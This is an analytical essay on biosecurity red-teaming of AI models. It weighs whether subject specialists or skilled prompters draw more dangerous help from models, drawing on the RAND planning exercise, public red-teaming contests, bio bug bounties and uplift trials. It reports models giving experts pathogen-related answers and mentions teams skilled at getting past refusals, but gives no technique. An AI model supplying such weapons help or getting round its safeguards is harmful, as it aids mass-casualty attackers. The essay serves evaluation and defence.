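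The red-team exercises for Mythos 5.1 provide the best support for Esvelt's account of how an informed tester gets more from a model. The model tended to start with an optimistic plan that played down practical obstacles, but it readily revised the plan when someone objected. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Mythos 5, by contrast, had recovered poorly when reviewers pointed out its mistakes, so the benefit of challenging a model may vary between versions.

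All of these observations rest on a few people's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological (CB) findings, agreed that the model probably could not replace the world's leading weapons specialists. But it criticised Anthropic for relying heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. It also found no sign that a third party had checked the results.

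### Scientists' transcripts in the press

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) brought threat-aware testing to a much wider audience. It drew on more than a dozen conversations that experts had shared with the newspaper, on topics from obtaining biological material to planning an attack.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer. The chatbot described how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. The developer added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them inadequate.

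Relman's account sounds more like stage 3 than stage 2, because the model volunteered ideas he had not asked about. It is hard to be sure, since he was already an authority on such threats and outsiders cannot test the chatbot without knowing its name. He was also looking for dangerous answers and knew enough to recognise them, so his experience is weak evidence about what an ordinary biologist would have found.

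Esvelt shared conversations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, had used a Google research tool to obtain a long set of instructions for making a virus. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have considerably helped someone with malicious intent.

All three developers told The New York Times that the transcripts lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations was public and harmless. OpenAI said one of his examples would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do damage. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act on it.

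The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies for spreading infection creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI. If Kuhn and Palacios are right, the dangerous user would be someone who knows the subject well, like the testers.

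Without a comparison group, the transcripts show only that models gave these answers to these people. The scientists chose which conversations to share, so the frequency of such answers is unknown, and a dozen alarming conversations could have come from fifteen attempts or fifteen hundred. Anthropic's reports on real misuse have the same limitation, since the company said in a statement quoted by WDBO that it selects the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

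The transcripts also don't settle the argument over public information. To settle it, researchers would need similar experts to attempt the same tasks without the model, as in trials that compare specialists using a model with specialists using only the internet. In Esvelt's experiment, the magazine article served as a rough check of this kind, and it scored higher than the average biologist with a model.

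A developer deciding whether to block a particular answer needs much less evidence, because one bad output is enough. Esvelt argued that companies cannot fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it. After the newspaper enquired, Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the anonymous scientist's.

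## Can skill with language models replace subject knowledge?

Prompting skill may explain part of Esvelt's lead over the ten biologists. Testing the effect of that skill alone requires people who are experienced with models but untrained in biology. The closest public test is a RAND study from January 2024, which included one such team. Its conclusions about AI are outdated because it used models from the summer of 2023, but its comparison of teams is still useful.

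### Fifteen teams and four scenarios

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) divided 45 researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, into 15 teams of three. Each team played a hostile group and planned a biological attack under one of four scenarios, which set out the group's aims and resources. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Nobody carried out any part of the plans, so the scores measure planning, not laboratory skill.

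Twelve of the teams were mixed. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience, and someone with relevant language model experience. Three mixed teams worked on each scenario. One, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other two could also use a model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B", which RAND did not identify.

Every team received a two-page guide to using an AI assistant, including advice on writing prompts and dealing with refusals. The guide probably narrowed the gap between people new to language models and experienced users.

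Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two sides with a geometric mean:

Overall score = √(biology score × operations score)

This penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both sides gets 3 overall, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

Mixed teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those without. The 0.22-point difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64), and with so few teams the study could have detected only differences of about one point or more. No team produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

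### Six teams on the same scenario

RAND gave one of the scenarios to three extra teams. Two of them, the "operations teams" in the table below, had relevant operational experience but little background in biology or language models. The third, the "prompting team", was highly experienced with language models and good at getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added this team partway through the study because the mixed teams were struggling to get useful help from the models.

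| Team | What it used | Biology | Operations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | LLM A and internet | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Mixed | LLM B and internet | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Operations | LLM A and internet | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Operations | LLM B and internet | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Prompting | LLM B and internet | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

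RAND's figures for the second operations team are inconsistent, since scores of 3.00 and 1.25 should give 1.94 overall. The team ranks last of the 15 whether we use RAND's overall score or 1.94.

The other operations team came third from last. Both teams lacked two skills, so their results can't show which skill they needed more. RAND had no similar team working without a model and acknowledged that it could not tell how much worse these teams would have done with only the internet.

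Their disadvantage also varied widely between models. The mixed team beat the operations team by 1.99 points with LLM B, but by only 0.25 with LLM A. On biology alone, the mixed team with LLM A scored lower than the operations team, although RAND's suggested line-up included a biologist. It had concentrated on operations and built its plan on mistaken biological assumptions. Including a biologist evidently doesn't guarantee that a team gets the biology right.

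The prompting team had the highest overall score in the study, nearly double the average of the two mixed teams that had a model for the same scenario. It came first on operations and tied for second on biology.

### Prompting skill or careful reading?

Mouton and colleagues attributed the prompting team's biology score mainly to diligent reading and skilful interpretation of published research during the exercise, although these scores seem to show that skill with language models can more than replace subject knowledge. After studying the chat logs and talking to the team, they concluded that its skill at getting past refusals had not affected its performance. The team also had not relied on the model for the main tactics of its plan.

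Walsh (2024) concluded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that who is on a team probably matters more than whether the team has a model. Walsh says the team read papers about language models, which would point to machine learning knowledge, but RAND's report refers to biology papers.

If RAND is right, general research ability may explain the prompting team's success. People who can find and understand technical papers can learn part of an unfamiliar subject in seven weeks. In that case, the team succeeded with some subject knowledge, which it acquired along the way.

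One difficulty with this explanation is that all 45 participants were researchers. The operations teams had the same internet access and time limit and still did badly, so the relevant ability would have to be something narrower, such as practice in reading scientific papers. People who work with language models may well have that practice, but RAND did not measure it.

Chat logs are also better evidence of what a team got from a model than of how much the team's experience helped. Experienced users may recognise sooner that a model is not worth asking, and spend the time reading instead. Some of the mixed teams with LLM B complained about how long it took to check its answers. Another was pleased with the information it got but received the lowest score of any mixed team. If the prompting team's experience helped it avoid wasted effort or misplaced trust, the logs would contain little sign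 of clever prompting.

RAND found that skill at handling refusals made no difference, but the prompting team used LLM B, whose safeguards the mixed team working on the same scenario had found easy to get around. The skill would have been more useful with LLM A, which refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines.

### How secure was first place?

The prompting team started and finished later than the others, and four judges scored its plan instead of eight. Its plan also didn't go through the formal adjudication, a two-day meeting at which the judges explained their highest and lowest scores for each plan and then scored it again. The other plans' scores fell by more than 0.50 points on average in that process.

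The next-best plan scored 5.11, 0.13 points behind the prompting team's. The prompting team would have dropped to second place if its plan had lost the typical number of points at the meeting, or if any one of its four judges had scored it one point lower.

The prompting team's lead over the teams with the same scenario is more reliable. The plan that scored 5.11 came from the scenario the judges considered biologically easiest, whereas the prompting team had one of the harder ones. In that scenario, it beat the best mixed team by 1.67 points, about three times the average loss.

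Scores of mixed teams working on the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With that spread, a team no different from the mixed teams would score as far from their average as the prompting team did about 3 times in 100. After a deduction of half a point, the figure rises to about 8 in 100. The prompting team's high score was therefore probably more than luck, but with only one team of three people, we cannot tell which of their characteristics produced it.

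Mouton and colleagues mention other differences between teams, including how much time members could commit, how ambitious an attack they chose to plan and how much they already knew about the relevant research. One mixed team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

### The team that was missing

None of the 15 teams had expertise in biology without skill with language models. The two-by-two design requires such a team, and a biologist who has hardly used a chatbot is the sort of person a developer might recruit as an expert tester.

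The scores for LLM B show how much depends on this gap. The team with neither skill scored 1.25, the prompting team 5.24 and the mixed team 3.24. If a biology-only team had scored *S*, the main effect of subject knowledge would have been:

[(*S* − 1.25) + (3.24 − 5.24)] ÷ 2 = (*S* − 3.25) ÷ 2

Subject knowledge would have appeared helpful on average if the biologists had scored above 3.25, and harmful if they had scored below it. Whatever they scored, the interaction would have been negative because the mixed team did so much worse than the prompting team, and the two skills would have looked like substitutes.

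These figures don't show that adding a biologist makes a prompting team worse. Each comes from one team, and the mixed team's members did not each have both skills. RAND's suggested line-up for the mixed team included one experienced user of language models, while the prompting team had three. A fairer comparison would keep the number of skilled prompters the same and change only the biology expertise. Anthropic's later crop-disease exercises came closer to this, but had no team without a biologist.

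The age of the models limits what the study can show about prompting in particular, because even an excellent prompter can't get much help from a model that has little to offer. RAND researchers have since taken a different view of what models can do, with Brent and McKelvey concluding by 2025 that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Recent models can also find and read papers, so a team today could give them some of the work that RAND credited to the prompting team. A study from 2023 can't show whether this would make research ability less important or give good researchers an even bigger lead.

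### Who wins public contests?

Public red-teaming contests attract many more people than RAND's exercise did, and they offer prizes for making models misbehave. But we can learn little from the winners' backgrounds unless we also know the entrants' backgrounds. If 95 per cent of the entrants were machine learning specialists and everyone had the same chance of winning, all ten winners would be specialists about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

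*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants in a 2024 contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, produced 200 reports on flaws in OLMo, an openly available language model, and won $7,400. It describes two of the participants in detail, a "security engineer" and a "policy researcher".

The security engineer began by submitting single examples of harmful answers, which the judges rejected because they wanted evidence of systematic failure. The judges then introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and $500 prizes for systematic flaws. So many people submitted one-off ways past the safeguards that the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. After several discussions with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate broader failures and won $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

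The policy researcher, who had experience testing neural networks, noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as endorsing its use for legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an account of the same discovery by the winner of the prize for best single submission, who is almost certainly the same person. The winner credits understanding what the judges meant by a flaw, knowing in general what language models can do, and having a sense of which failures are likely to hurt people.

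Legal training was not among the reasons. The winner first tried to get the model to agree with common misreadings of the law, but checking each answer required close reading. They then switched to a type of error that was obvious without legal knowledge. This was a sensible way to win, but it suggests that testers without subject knowledge may come to favour hazards they can verify themselves over those that only a specialist would recognise. The winner also thought that lawyers would be best at finding gaps in a model's safeguards on legal advice.

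In a 2025 contest, OpenAI invited the public to look for flaws in its open-weight models, which anyone can download. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that a team from a machine learning research group finished in the top 20 of more than 600. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance tools, was among the ten winners. The contest was about hazards such as deception and models that find shortcuts to a high score, and machine learning researchers are the subject-matter experts on those topics. The results therefore don't show that machine learning knowledge matters more than subject knowledge.

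People who red-team language models outside contests often have similar backgrounds. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, all with a background in computer science. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the safeguards described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It had asked applicants how much experience they had getting past language models' safeguards, and most of those it recruited had some.

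Wider surveys don't settle whether these backgrounds help. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found that some required no particular expertise, while others required licensed professionals. But their experiment tested the effect of written instructions and held expertise fixed.

### What the prizes reward

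A contest's scoring rules partly determine which skills appear to matter. At the 2023 DEF CON contest, according to the public broadcaster KQED, contestants could earn 20 points for making a model produce false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for making it show bias against a group. One organiser hoped that people from different backgrounds would bring different ways of speaking and thinking. The contest had 2,244 participants, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, so it probably had plenty of that variety. But fixed points for each type of bad answer favour people who can produce many of them quickly, and give a specialist little reason to look for one that is unusually dangerous.

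Having many testers doesn't guarantee new discoveries either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that an early public contest run by OpenAI revealed few safety problems that the company's internal red teams had not already noticed, although it showed which forms of attack were most common.

The 2024 contest's rules left more room for subject knowledge. In its scoring guide, AI Village, which hosted the contest, called "is this a violation" the core question and advised entrants to specialise in one kind of harm. Most entrants still concentrated on getting past safeguards. McGregor and colleagues think they were able to judge all the reports partly because the entrants had such similar experience. Even so, they needed advice from subject specialists, including legal experts, and they expect that a more varied group of entrants would need more specialised judges.

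OpenAI's 2025 contest came closer to rewarding what a specialist might add. Infosecurity Magazine lists severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility among the judging criteria. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, also notes the emphasis on previously unidentified vulnerabilities. One severe, original finding could therefore beat many familiar ones, if the judges could recognise it.

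OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has a much narrower purpose. It offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat the model's safeguards on all five preset biology questions with a single approach. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme ongoing and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI had promised to invite trusted biology red-teamers, but they have little opportunity to use their biology, and someone who knows none could win, because OpenAI has already chosen the hazards and written the questions.

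OpenAI's bounty is a reasonable way to test safeguards, which contestants regularly get past. Other sponsors are spending heavily on the same skill. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was offering $300,000 in October 2026 for ways past the safeguards of leading models. But a biologist might discover that an answer the model gives freely is more dangerous than its developer realised. OpenAI's bounty would pay nothing for that, because there would be no safeguard to defeat.

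## Do specialists gain more from a model than students or beginners?

An uplift trial can show whether specialists gain more from a model than people with less training, if it includes both groups. RAND's exercise and the public contests could not show this. If specialists gain more than students, subject knowledge probably helps people get more out of the model. OpenAI appears to have run the only published trial that tested both groups on the same tasks. It used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models.

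### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

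| Average gain from GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (did the answer include the key steps?) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Completeness (did it include the necessary details?) | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only the total score, but doesn't specify for which group. OpenAI also suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from the length of the answers, because language models write down everything, whereas people searching the internet often leave out details they have found.

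The 0.63-point difference is an interaction effect, and the trial was too small to measure it well. With 25 people in each of the four groups, its standard error is 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ were 1.5 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.8 points, so the experts might have gained much more than the students or somewhat less. The interval would exclude zero only if σ were below 0.8 points.

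### The experts had a different model

A larger trial with the same design would still not have isolated the effect of expertise, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version, and OpenAI observed that they spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found signs of a refusal in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'.

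The research version also gave more detailed answers. In one example it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10, and it gave more figures and more sources, some of them invented. The rubrics rewarded answers that included every step and detail, so the extra detail could have raised the experts' scores whatever they asked. If the research version alone added 0.6 points more than the standard version, expertise would have made almost no difference to the gain. OpenAI could have checked this by giving some students the research version, but it restricted that version to the experts for security reasons.

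About half of the students used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, although the groups were too small for this to be conclusive. Practice was also less likely to matter than in ordinary use, because everyone received training in how to use a model and the experts had no refusals to overcome.

OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. The students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25, so they may not represent undergraduates, let alone people with no biology background. In a sample of ten responses from each group, the experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions, which is the most direct evidence that they used it differently. This fits the prediction that specialists ask better questions, but OpenAI did not test whether the extra detail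 produced better answers.

### PhD-level biologists with Claude

Anthropic has since found larger gains among biologists with doctorates. In a series of trials, it asked them to write a complete laboratory procedure for a virus that is difficult to work with. The consultancy Deloitte designed the task and a rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for three models. It lists the score with each model and the ratio of that score to that of a comparison group that used only the internet. Dividing the score by the ratio gives the comparison group's score.

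| Model | Score with the model (maximum 1) | Score without it | Ratio | Gain | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

The gain from Opus 4.5 was more than three times the gain from Sonnet 3.7. Scores rose partly because both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time also raised the comparison group's score, so it should not account for most of the growth in the gain.

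In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of Claude Mythos Preview with 28 biologists and five runs in which the model worked alone. Twelve biologists used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The best procedure still had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

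The five runs without people averaged 4.0 critical failures and scored at least as well as half of the biologists who had used the same model. The model had extra tools in these runs, so the comparison isn't quite fair, and five runs is a small sample. But the result raises the possibility that the biologists gained so much because the model supplied knowledge of the task that they lacked, and that they added little of their own.

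A specialist's large gain is poor evidence of skilful elicitation, because someone who copied the model's first answer would also show a large gain if that answer was better than their own work. These trials show that people with doctorates in biology can benefit substantially from a model, but they included no students or beginners, so they can't show whether those groups would have benefited more.

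### Gain, final level and danger

Much of the disagreement about who benefits most comes from confusing three quantities. A person's gain is their score with a model minus the score they would have got without it. Their final level is their score with the model. The danger of that level depends on what someone could do with work of that quality, which may be nothing until the work is nearly perfect.

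The scores in this table are invented. Suppose that a plan has a realistic chance of working only if it scores at least 75.

| | Without a model | With a model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Student | 30 | 54 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Specialist | 64 | 80 | 16 | 1.25 |

The beginner gains the most from the model, but the specialist still ends with the highest score. The model creates a new danger only with the specialist, even though it helps the specialist least. If a better model later raised the beginner's score to 76, a far larger group of people would pose that danger.

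On two of the five tasks in OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised students' scores to about the level of experts who had only the internet. This result is striking if the question is whether a model can replace training, but the scores of experts who also had GPT-4 are more relevant to the most capable attackers.

Who gains more can also depend on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If a beginner's score rises from 5 to 15 and a specialist's from 50 to 75, the beginner has the larger ratio (3 versus 1.5), but the specialist has gained more points (25 versus 10). In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite a trial in which beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without. That is more than double the ratio for biologists using Opus 4.5, but the tasks were different, and Chan and colleagues warn against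 comparing gains across studies that differ this much.

Ratios are especially awkward for testing specialists because the result can depend on how well people do without the model. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. If a group scored more than 0.5 without a model, the ratio could never reach 2, because the maximum score is 1. The published ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold. The group with the model scored 0.668, which would have given a ratio of 2.4 if the comparison group had done as badly as the one in the Opus 4 trial.

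The counts of critical failures come closer to measuring danger. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of *m* failures would give this chance of a procedure with none:

(1 − *m*/18)¹⁸

The chance of a flawless document is about 1 in 3,700 at the Opus 4.6 average of 6.6 and about 1 in 140 at the Mythos Preview average of 4.3. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8, it would be about 1 in 7. These are only rough illustrations, because real failures are neither independent nor equally likely, but they show why danger can rise quickly near the end of a fairly steady improvement. Someone with a flawless document would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic notes is difficult for experts too.

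### When the specialist could already do it

Most of the specialists in virology and weapons defence who red-teamed Mythos Preview judged that their plans had only narrow gaps. Anthropic gave this little weight, because such experts can devise credible plans without a model. It relied mainly on their ratings, from 0 to 4, of how much the model had helped. The median was 2, meaning that the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

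These ratings measure gain less reliably than a comparison group would, because people have to guess how they would have done without the model. In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average than people without it, but they didn't rate the tasks as any easier.

Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently observed that the model helped most where the user knew least, which would mean that beginners gain more. But one of them cautioned that people may get this impression partly because they can't recognise errors outside their own field. A virologist reading the model's advice on engineering, like a beginner reading its advice on virology, may mistake wrong advice for help.

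Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and assess the answers. Scientists from neighbouring fields could use a model to work in a new subject, while specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. If so, people in the middle of the range of expertise would gain the most, and a study that compared only beginners and specialists would miss them. This is plausible, but no published trial has tested it by giving all of these groups the same tasks.

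### Specialists and newer models

Anthropic's crop-disease exercises come closest to comparing specialists and generalists on recent models. Every participant had a model, so the exercises show how well each group did with one, not how much each gained from it. Anthropic interpreted the generalists' success with Claude Mythos 5 as a sign that the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. Without the model, the generalists would probably have done worse than the specialists, though nobody tested this. If so, the generalists must have gained more from it.

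The gains were probably large for everyone. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed it without the model. A trial with a comparison group would be stronger evidence than either judgement. But if these judgements are even roughly right, a task can be so large that a specialist without AI would fall almost as far short of finishing it as a generalist.

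In other Anthropic exercises, participants felt they had gained a lot but did not reach a dangerous level. In a trial of Mythos 5, five teams of three planned biological attacks. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry exercise, people with doctorates in other fields said the model made up for expertise they lacked, and they did significantly better than a group with only the internet.

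When testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked scientists on its fellowship programme to try to design a dangerous agent. The model contributed substantially to the designs and helped sort good ideas from bad ones, but the fellows found they had to draw on their subject knowledge to phrase questions that elicited useful answers. Their plans were only marginally feasible. Nobody gave the same assignment to people without that knowledge, so the fellows' impression that they needed it remains untested.

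In November 2026, OpenAI instead invited two leading pandemic experts to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, according to the system card, quoted at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The experts looked for sensitive information about biological threats, including non-public information. This resembles Esvelt's proposal to bring in scientists who already know about a threat.

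OpenAI told the two experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The experts concluded that the model struggled to combine known biological ideas into new threats. Their knowledge helped them judge the answers, but the instructions kept them from using much of it in their questions. Experts who were free to use their knowledge in their prompts might have got more from the model.

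### Should developers test beginners or specialists?

Developers' warnings have tended to focus on beginners. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its coming models to increase the risk of biological weapons, particularly from people with little or no scientific training. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI's "High" biological capability rating for ChatGPT Agent meant the system might meaningfully help novices. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

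The main argument for focusing on beginners is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose that for every specialist who wants to cause mass harm there are 1,000 beginners who do. A model raises the specialist's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and each beginner's from zero to 1 in 100,000. This adds 0.02 expected attacks by specialists and 0.01 by beginners. If the next model raises each beginner's chance to 1 in 10,000, the beginners' figure rises to 0.1, five times the specialists'. No trial of ordinary size could detect a chance that small, so a study that finds no successful beginners offers limited reassurance about a very large population.

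People who favour testing specialists reply that attackers have often had training. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, but its biological attacks failed. A model might be most dangerous when used by people like the cult's members, who had money, equipment and some of the necessary knowledge.

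OpenAI drew a related lesson from its 2024 trial. Dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks have been rare, so it thought the obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access and expertise. Specialists already have both. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about governments. Their relative gain from a model may be small because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

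Testing specialists could also give earlier warning, much as Esvelt argued for threat-aware experts, because people who can ask precise questions should find a new capability useful before beginners do. It is unclear how much earlier the warning would come. If a model can complete a task almost alone, specialists and beginners may start to succeed at about the same time. The runs in which Mythos Preview worked without people suggest this, as do the generalists' results on crop disease, although those generalists were biologists with doctorates. Specialists will also gain little on tasks they can already do, so testing them gives early warning only if the tasks are hard for them.

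Anthropic has changed its higher threshold in a way that affects whom it needs to test. In the Mythos Preview card, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped attackers such as expert-backed teams make new and more destructive weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, many models already met this definition because they make people more productive in general. By Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had redefined the threshold so that a model crosses it if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

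Under the newer definition, the main test is whether a team without such a specialist can match a team with one. This is easier to interpret than "significant help", but it gives less weight to how much a model helps specialists who already have the relevant skills. Anthropic had said it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up such specialists' weapons work. A developer using only the newer definition could correctly conclude that its model does not replace a specialist and still miss a large gain among the most capable attackers.

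Specialists are also more likely to have legitimate access to a model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. In OpenAI's 2024 comparison, experts used a less guarded version than students, which confounded the results, but that difference in access is now fairly realistic. A trial that reproduced it would help estimate the risk from insiders, though it could not isolate the effect of their expertise.

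In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warned that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give a malicious actor significant help. With a model that strong, it isn't safe to ignore either specialists or less expert users. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting gains separately for each level of expertise, which would at least let readers see whether a low average hid a large gain in one group.

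### No laboratory trial with specialists

All the specialist trials so far have tested writing and planning. No one appears to have published a randomised trial in which experienced biologists carry out laboratory work with and without a model. The laboratory trials that Chan and colleagues cite in their September 2026 review tested beginners. The review also mentions CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully, but that demonstration doesn't show how the researchers would have done without help.

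The gap matters because subject knowledge might affect a model's usefulness most in the laboratory. An experienced biologist could describe a failed experiment accurately, pick the most plausible of the model's explanations and carry out the suggested fix. Someone who has never done the work might struggle with all of this even if the model's advice were excellent. But an expert may also solve the problem from experience and never need to ask. Anthropic says it is supporting longer-term studies of laboratory skills and practical know-how, and these may show which effect is larger.

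Specialists are expensive to recruit, and they vary widely, which makes small trials unreliable. A researcher with three years' experience of one technique and a professor with twenty years' experience of another may both count as experts. One remedy is a crossover trial, which compares each specialist with themselves. Each participant does two equally difficult tasks, one with a model and one without, and half of the participants use the model first.

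A crossover trial needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial with the same precision, where *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. If *r* is 0.6, it needs one-fifth as many, so 20 specialists in a crossover trial could provide about as much information as 100 in an ordinary one.

The drawback of this design is that people who use the model first may learn something from it that helps them with the second task. The trial would then underestimate the model's benefit, particularly for participants who learn quickly. Using unrelated techniques for the two tasks would reduce this problem, but it would be harder to make the tasks equally difficult, and the correlation that makes the design efficient would probably be lower.

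## How much of a model's ability do beginners reach?

Researchers have tested beginners on written tasks and in the laboratory. One of the written studies also includes a model-alone score, which is the score a model gets without a participant. A participant could match that score by copying the model's answer. Anyone who scores lower has either failed to get that answer or failed to use it, so the gap is a rough measure of the capability that a test with beginners would miss.

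### Eight sets of biology problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI models for some questions and only the internet for others. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one coding task each, either with or without models.

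The models were among the best of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants could ask several models the same question. Participants had 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for beginners with models as for beginners without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). After statistical adjustment, accuracy without models was about 5 per cent, which gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 per cent. Beginners with models therefore gave about three and a half times as many right answers, but they still got more than four in five wrong. Three and a half is a fairer figure than 4.16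 to compare with the ratio of 1.97 for biologists using Claude Opus 4.5, although the tasks were different.

Four of the task sets have scores for specialists who had the internet but no model, and beginners with models beat the specialists on three of them. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the beginners scored 27.7 per cent and the specialists 22.2. On questions about working with human pathogens, the beginners scored 41.3 per cent and the specialists 31.0. The specialists did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent to the beginners' 25.3.

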